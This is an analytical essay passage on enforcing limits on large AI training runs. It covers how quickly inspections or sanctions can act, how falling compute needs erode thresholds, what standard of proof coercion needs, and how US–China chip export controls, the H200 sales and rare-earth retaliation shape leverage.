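A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. MIRI's draft treaty assumes each chip computes about two and a half times as fast, which would shorten these runs to roughly 116 and 12 days.

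The table compares the slower estimates with some of the responses from earlier sections. It assumes that the coercer notices on the first day of the run and starts the procedure at once.

| Response | Time needed | Ready before a 29-day run ends? | Ready before a 290-day run ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under MIRI's draft | About 8 days, plus the Council's decision | Yes, if the Council is quick | Yes |
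| Syria in 2013, from sarin attack to arrival of inspectors | 41 days | No | Yes |
| EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, from first formal requests to latest replies | About 90 days, with no formal proceedings yet | No | Yes |
| US Entity List after blocked end-use checks | At least 120 days | No | Yes |
| US trading ban after blocked audit inspections | 2 years | No | No |

Slow detection makes this worse. If the coercer took a month to notice, even the challenge inspection would happen after the shorter run had finished. With the longer run, the coercer could take five months to notice and still have time to put a company on the Entity List.

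Even a quick penalty may not stop a training run. An embargo halted ZTE's main operations within weeks because the company constantly needed new parts. But a data centre already has its chips, so cutting off supplies would mainly affect the next run. A fine may not stop the current run either, since the developer pays later and can keep training while it appeals.

Few measures can interrupt a training run. A cloud provider can close the account of a developer that rents its chips. A government can order a company on its territory to stop, and can cut the company's power if it disobeys. If there were chips that had to renew a licence, they could stop when the licence expired. If a rival state trains on its own ordinary chips, outsiders could interrupt the training only by sabotage or attack.

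The threat of later punishment can still deter a training run if the coercer can prove what happened and the penalty outlasts the benefit. That should be enough to deter many companies, which expect to do business under the same regulator for years. It is less likely to deter a government that believes the finished model would put it permanently ahead. Such a government could copy the model within hours, and sanctions would not remove its knowledge of how to train another.

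A coercer can gain time by acting before training begins. In 2024 the American company xAI took about four months to install 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis. That was unusually fast, but still four times as long as the 29-day run. A demand that took effect when chips arrived or construction began would give inspectors a chance to enter before the site could train anything. It would also apply to harmless data centres, so the penalty for missing the first deadline would have to be mild.

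Inspectors can also check records afterwards through compute accounting, in which an operator explains how it used its chips and inspectors assess whether the unexplained time was enough for a forbidden run. If the owner of 100,000 chips could not account for 5 percent of their time over a year, the missing work could amount to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than half of a 10^26 FLOP run, but enough for about sixty runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. A strict limit therefore requires much better records than a loose one.

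### When the same ability takes less compute

Any limit on training compute becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a wide uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using only about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 chips, the run would take 36 days instead of 290. A coercer that kept the old threshold would miss the run. If it lowered the threshold, it would have less time to respond and would need to look for smaller sites. A 10^24 FLOP run would take 29 days on 1,000 chips, and satellites cannot reliably find a site of that size.

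Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. Inspectors can watch a known chip at any threshold, and the few factories that make advanced chips will be hard to replace for some years. Small hidden sites are easier to replace, and inspectors don't know where they are. A lower threshold also requires the target to accept inspection of more buildings and companies than it originally agreed to.

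Governments could try to slow the improvement by restricting research into better algorithms, but that is even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Some methods can only be shown to work at large scale, and testing them would expose the researchers. He also expects that criminalizing the research would cut effort to perhaps 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. The figure is probably too optimistic where the government itself orders the research.

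Reinforcement learning weakens compute limits in another way. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This can add a good deal of ability for relatively little compute. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind its R1 model took less than two weeks on 512 chips, a twentieth of the number that satellites can reliably find. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit for further training partly for this reason. But some runs are large. In the same year, xAI indicated that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the training before it.

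A model can also do better on hard problems if it has longer to work on them, or if many copies work together. This involves no training, so even a perfect training detector would find nothing. Reinforcement learning is also difficult for detectors, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it would for customers. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings nor Kimpson and colleagues' simulations included reinforcement learning.

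Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover further training and everyday use as well as the first large training run. A coercer would then be demanding to see how a country uses its AI day to day, including in its army and intelligence services. That is a far larger demand than a limit on rare, enormous training runs, and the target would resist it much harder.

### How much proof, and who judges it

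In 2007, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor. They had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore declined Israel's request to bomb it. Israel, which felt more threatened, bombed the reactor itself.

Harack and colleagues treat the certainty a state requires as a political choice, and a little arithmetic shows why the choice should depend on the penalty. Let P be the probability that the target is cheating, M the harm from letting a cheat go, and F the harm from punishing an honest target. Punishment makes sense when:

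P > F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary inspection did a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, a 9 percent chance of a violation would justify demanding an inspection. If mistaken sanctions did as much harm as a missed violation, the coercer should be more than 50 percent sure of a violation before imposing them. If a mistaken attack did twenty times as much harm as a missed violation, the coercer should be more than 95 percent sure before attacking.

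Suppose a coercer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a site is cheating, and then a sensor raises an alarm. If the sensor catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest sites, the probability of cheating rises to about 77 percent, which is enough for sanctions but not for an attack. An alarm from a second, equally good source would raise it to 99 percent, but only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. Two power sensors might not be independent, because the same innocent work could set off both, so a sensor and a whistleblower with documents would be a better pair.

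*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to show that an AI system will be harmful. A coercer would therefore do better to accuse a target of something countable, such as missing chips or an undeclared building, than of training a dangerous model.

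Whoever judges the evidence also has to persuade others. A coercer that relies on its own intelligence can act fastest, but it may have to reveal its sources to win allies, and the target will call the evidence invented. An international body is slower but more credible. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorise searches. A coerced government might withhold that consent, so the demand itself would have to specify the judge.

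Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. No government has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. MIRI's draft sets a yearly quota of challenge inspections, which assumes that governments would be much more willing to accuse one another.

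An independent judge also makes little difference if the coercer ignores the verdict. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States trusted its own intelligence and invaded less than two weeks later.

Courts judge the evidence against a company, and that evidence can be simple. A regulator that asks for training logs by a certain date only has to show that the company missed the deadline.

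Refusal is also the easiest offence to prove against a rival state. A large unexplained power load, or chips missing from the register, should be enough to justify a demand for inspection. If the government has not agreed by the deadline, that refusal could justify sanctions without proof of what it was training. Justifying an attack would require evidence of what was happening inside the suspected site, which the coercer could rarely get without an informant or the inspectors it was trying to send in.

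## Whether the target can retaliate or do without

Even a penalty that requires no proof of cheating must harm the target to work. The earlier rule treats L, the target's loss if punished, as fixed, but a target can reduce that loss by finding other suppliers, or retaliate to make the coercer hesitate to punish it. China has done both. American AI developers have a different protection against European regulators, because the US government sometimes threatens Europe on their behalf.

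### How dependence becomes leverage

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states gain power from networks that companies built for profit. Payments, data and parts tend to flow through a few hubs, because most users gain by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 11 attacks, American officials searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

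The AI chip industry has similar hubs. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the only commercial machines that can print their finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, and the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with it.

For a coercer who wants inspections, cutting off the target's access conflicts with monitoring it. A Chinese company that rents American chips leaves records with the data centre's owner, and the chips can transmit their location. If Washington cuts the company off, it loses this information about what the company is doing. A cut-off also gives every other customer a reason to look for a supplier outside American control.

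Suppose that a country cut off from American chips would lose 30 units in the first year, and that the yearly loss would then shrink steadily to zero as its own factories caught up. If catching up took four years, the country would lose about 60 units in total. If it took two years, it would lose about 30. A government that would lose 40 units by admitting inspectors should accept them in the first case and refuse in the second, even if it is certain that the threat would be carried out. It can therefore make a future threat too weak to work by building factories early.

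### How much China can replace

China still makes few advanced chips. McGuire's estimate for 2026 is the lowest available, at about 2 percent of the computing power that American firms produce. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so the plan equals roughly 480,000 H100s. Huawei may well have missed that target, since American controls also restrict the fast memory these chips need.

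Smuggling adds an uncertain number of AI chips to China's supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In the best-known current case, American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 but did not visit the company until June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers sent through Malaysia went on to other destinations.

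Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips abroad, which is simpler. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time on them. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way, according to MeriTalk.

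China looks more self-sufficient in chips than it is because its firms rent chips abroad. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but that figure excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms use in other countries. Beijing can risk keeping American chips out of its home market partly because its leading developers can still train on them elsewhere.

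The November 2026 rule on remote access therefore threatens something Chinese developers would find hard to replace. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

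### The H200 sales

The H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best, is a case in which the coercer offered a supply and the target hesitated to take it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that BIS set the following month. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

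None of these terms let outsiders see what the chips would train. The US government asked for money and limits on quantity in exchange for chips that Chinese companies wanted, so the sales did not test whether offering chips could secure inspections.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) describes how deliveries remained negligible even as more buyers received licences, so American licences were not the main obstacle by then.

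Beijing held back imports of H200 chips until August, when it began to approve them case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but the Chinese authorities required most of them to stay outside the mainland. This let the companies use American chips without Chinese chipmakers losing customers at home.

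Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. According to Reuters reports cited by Financial Express, several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

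The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Even at $10,000 each, well below the usual price, they would be worth $6 billion, more than twice the reported sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the count may be too high. If the count is roughly right, Beijing left more computing power in warehouses than Huawei planned to produce in a year with its leading chip.

The value of an inducement depends on who receives it. ByteDance would probably have conceded a lot to get 100,000 H200s. But the Chinese government, which would have had to approve any inspections, considered the chips a threat to its own chip industry, so an offer of H200s in exchange for admitting inspectors might have had little value to it.

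### Whether sales preserve leverage

Supporters of chip sales to China think the sales keep it dependent on American chips. Huang has long argued that a ban hands the Chinese market to Nvidia's rivals there. Kessler said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Engineers who write software for Nvidia chips have to redo much of it to change suppliers. Nvidia's sales also displace Huawei's, which leaves Huawei with less money and experience to improve its chips. Washington could later threaten to stop deliveries, but only if it still allows them.

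Opponents point out that chips keep working for years after delivery. A later embargo cannot recover them, and Chinese developers go on training models with them. Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of helping to "give away America's technology advantage in AI" by leaving the overseas route open, and the objection applies at least as strongly to direct sales.

Each side is partly right. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power. If it imports, it adds 50 units a year from abroad and 5 from its own factories. After three years it has 265 units, and an embargo would cut its yearly growth from 55 units to 5. If it doesn't import, its factories grow faster and add 5, 10 and 20 units in successive years. After three years it has only 135 units, but an embargo would not slow its growth.

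Selling chips to a country therefore lets the seller threaten its future growth, but also makes the country better able to withstand that threat. The threat might be enough to get inspectors into new data centres, since a buyer that refused would get no more chips. It would be much less useful against a government that already had enough chips for the model it wanted to train. Several Chinese companies each received 10,000 chips, which would be enough for the 290-day run described earlier.

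Beijing limited imports because, like Huang, it expected American chips to hold back Chinese ones, which supports part of his argument. But the decision also shows that a supplier can't keep a country dependent without that country's consent. Selling only older chips might keep some advantage for the United States, and Trump has suggested that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A buyer that expects to get better chips soon without conditions has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for the current ones.

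### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of the metals.

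On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, the rule on half-owned subsidiaries mentioned earlier. Nine days later China announced much broader controls. They added five rare earths, some processing technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. They also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. Beijing would decide case by case whether makers of the most advanced chips could have these materials.

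Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November but did not impose it. He met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as an exchange in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions.

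Retaliation therefore got Washington to withdraw a penalty within six weeks, but it did not end the controls on AI chips, and China also gave up a new measure. Beijing kept the April licences, and deliveries of rare earths were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

When the year ran out in November 2026, China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and BIS did the same in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The American rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains.

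Despite the truce, Washington issued the remote-access rule a week later. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It had an easy opportunity to retaliate on 24 November, when its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to end. But it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

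Beijing may have been holding the threat of new rare-earth controls in reserve. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that such controls would destroy the truce and that China needed Trump's goodwill to stop further chip restrictions. The day after the extension, Washington announced a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the warning was meant partly to secure mineral shipments, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*.

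A demand for AI inspections would meet the same resistance. Suppose Washington values inspections at 50 and would lose 80 if China cut off rare earths. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance of retaliation, it expects to lose 40 and might still carry out its threat. At 75 percent it expects to lose 60, which is more than the inspections are worth, so it would not. China could lower p, the chance of punishment after refusal, by making retaliation seem more likely, even if it made no more chips.

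### Companies with a government behind them

A company cannot embargo a regulator, but its home government may be able to. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December his trade office named European firms that could face fees or restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. These threats concerned Europe's digital rules in general, but a company facing penalties under the EU's AI Act could hope for the same protection.

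Washington has carried out little of this. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen digital policy, and four campaigners from entering the country. It does not appear to have based any tariff or chip restriction on the digital rules. In November 2026 it proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on the EU, but it did so citing excess manufacturing capacity in Europe, according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026).

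Threats can work without being carried out. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has resisted more, continuing to fine American companies and beginning to enforce the AI Act on schedule. It may still choose milder penalties than it would have without the threats, but this would be hard to detect from outside.

Companies can also retaliate by withholding products. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU until April 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta kept some of its Llama models from European users. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he took this back within days. Apple and Meta gave up relatively little because they could hold back one product and keep selling others. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one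 family of models would lose more by withholding them.

Moving training abroad would do little to help a developer escape the EU's rules, which cover models sold in the EU wherever they are trained. An American developer that wanted to avoid inspectors at home would still need American chips abroad. The November rule requires licences to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. WilmerHale explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report every month. A developer that moved its headquarters to escape American law would lose the exemption.

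Lobbying against a verification requirement costs a developer less than moving to avoid it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require such audits. Newsom gave reasons for the veto other than the companies' opposition, but the developers avoided the audits without having to defy the state.

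### What pressure costs the coercer

Export controls also reduce sales for the coercer's own companies. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, an embargo costs the United States little while chips are scarce but will cost more when supply catches up with demand.

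Allies have objected more openly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies and partners were largely exempt. Most other countries could import about 50,000 H100s or the equivalent over three years, and companies could exceed the limits if they met security and reporting conditions. The rule was probably the closest Washington has come to trading chips for oversight across much of the world.

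The rule left Poland, Portugal and several other EU members out of the favoured group. The European Commission complained, and Nvidia also attacked the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, and in the same document imposed new licence requirements on the five countries in Asia and South America. Singapore and Malaysia, whose help American inspectors would need to check data centres there, are now also protesting against new American tariffs.

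Industry won exceptions in the new rule too. A foreign data centre does not need the licence to serve Chinese customers if it runs only "commercial recommender systems", the software that selects videos or products for users, and its supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems can run on the same chips that train language models, so somebody would have to check what the chips were doing, which the supplier's report does not do.

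The American government is also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A target that sees such divisions may wait for sympathetic officials in Washington to prevail.

### Which levers last longest

A government's authority over developers on its own territory should last longest, because it does not depend on a technical lead. The main danger to that authority is that the government comes to depend on the developer.

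Access to the European market should also give the EU leverage for many years, because Europe's customers will not disappear. This leverage is weaker, though, and American retaliation could make the EU reluctant to use it.

Chipmaking equipment will probably remain scarce in China for longer than chips will. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for it to produce working chips. ASML took nearly two decades to get from prototype to mass production. But China has never been allowed to buy these machines, so the restriction is denial rather than coercion unless somebody offers to lift it in return for inspections.

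China's leverage from rare earths may last about as long. After China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, but over the next decade or so Japan's dependence on China fell only from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. The threat of sabotage does not depend on trade, but it carries the risk of escalation described earlier.

Finished chips are likely to lose their value as leverage within a few years. China's chip production is growing from a low base, and Beijing already prefers to limit what it buys. Washington could probably get more in exchange for chips now than in 2030.

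Rented computing may currently be the strongest economic lever over Chinese developers, since a data centre can end their access in a day. But it is easy to weaken, because courts could narrow the rule, customers could spread their work over unconnected sites below the threshold, and foreign data centres could eventually install Chinese chips.

Tariffs are the least durable form of pressure. The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's 2025 tariffs in February 2026, and he has had to rebuild them under another law. The tariffs announced for China in November are still open to public comment, and the truce that limits them expires on 10 January.
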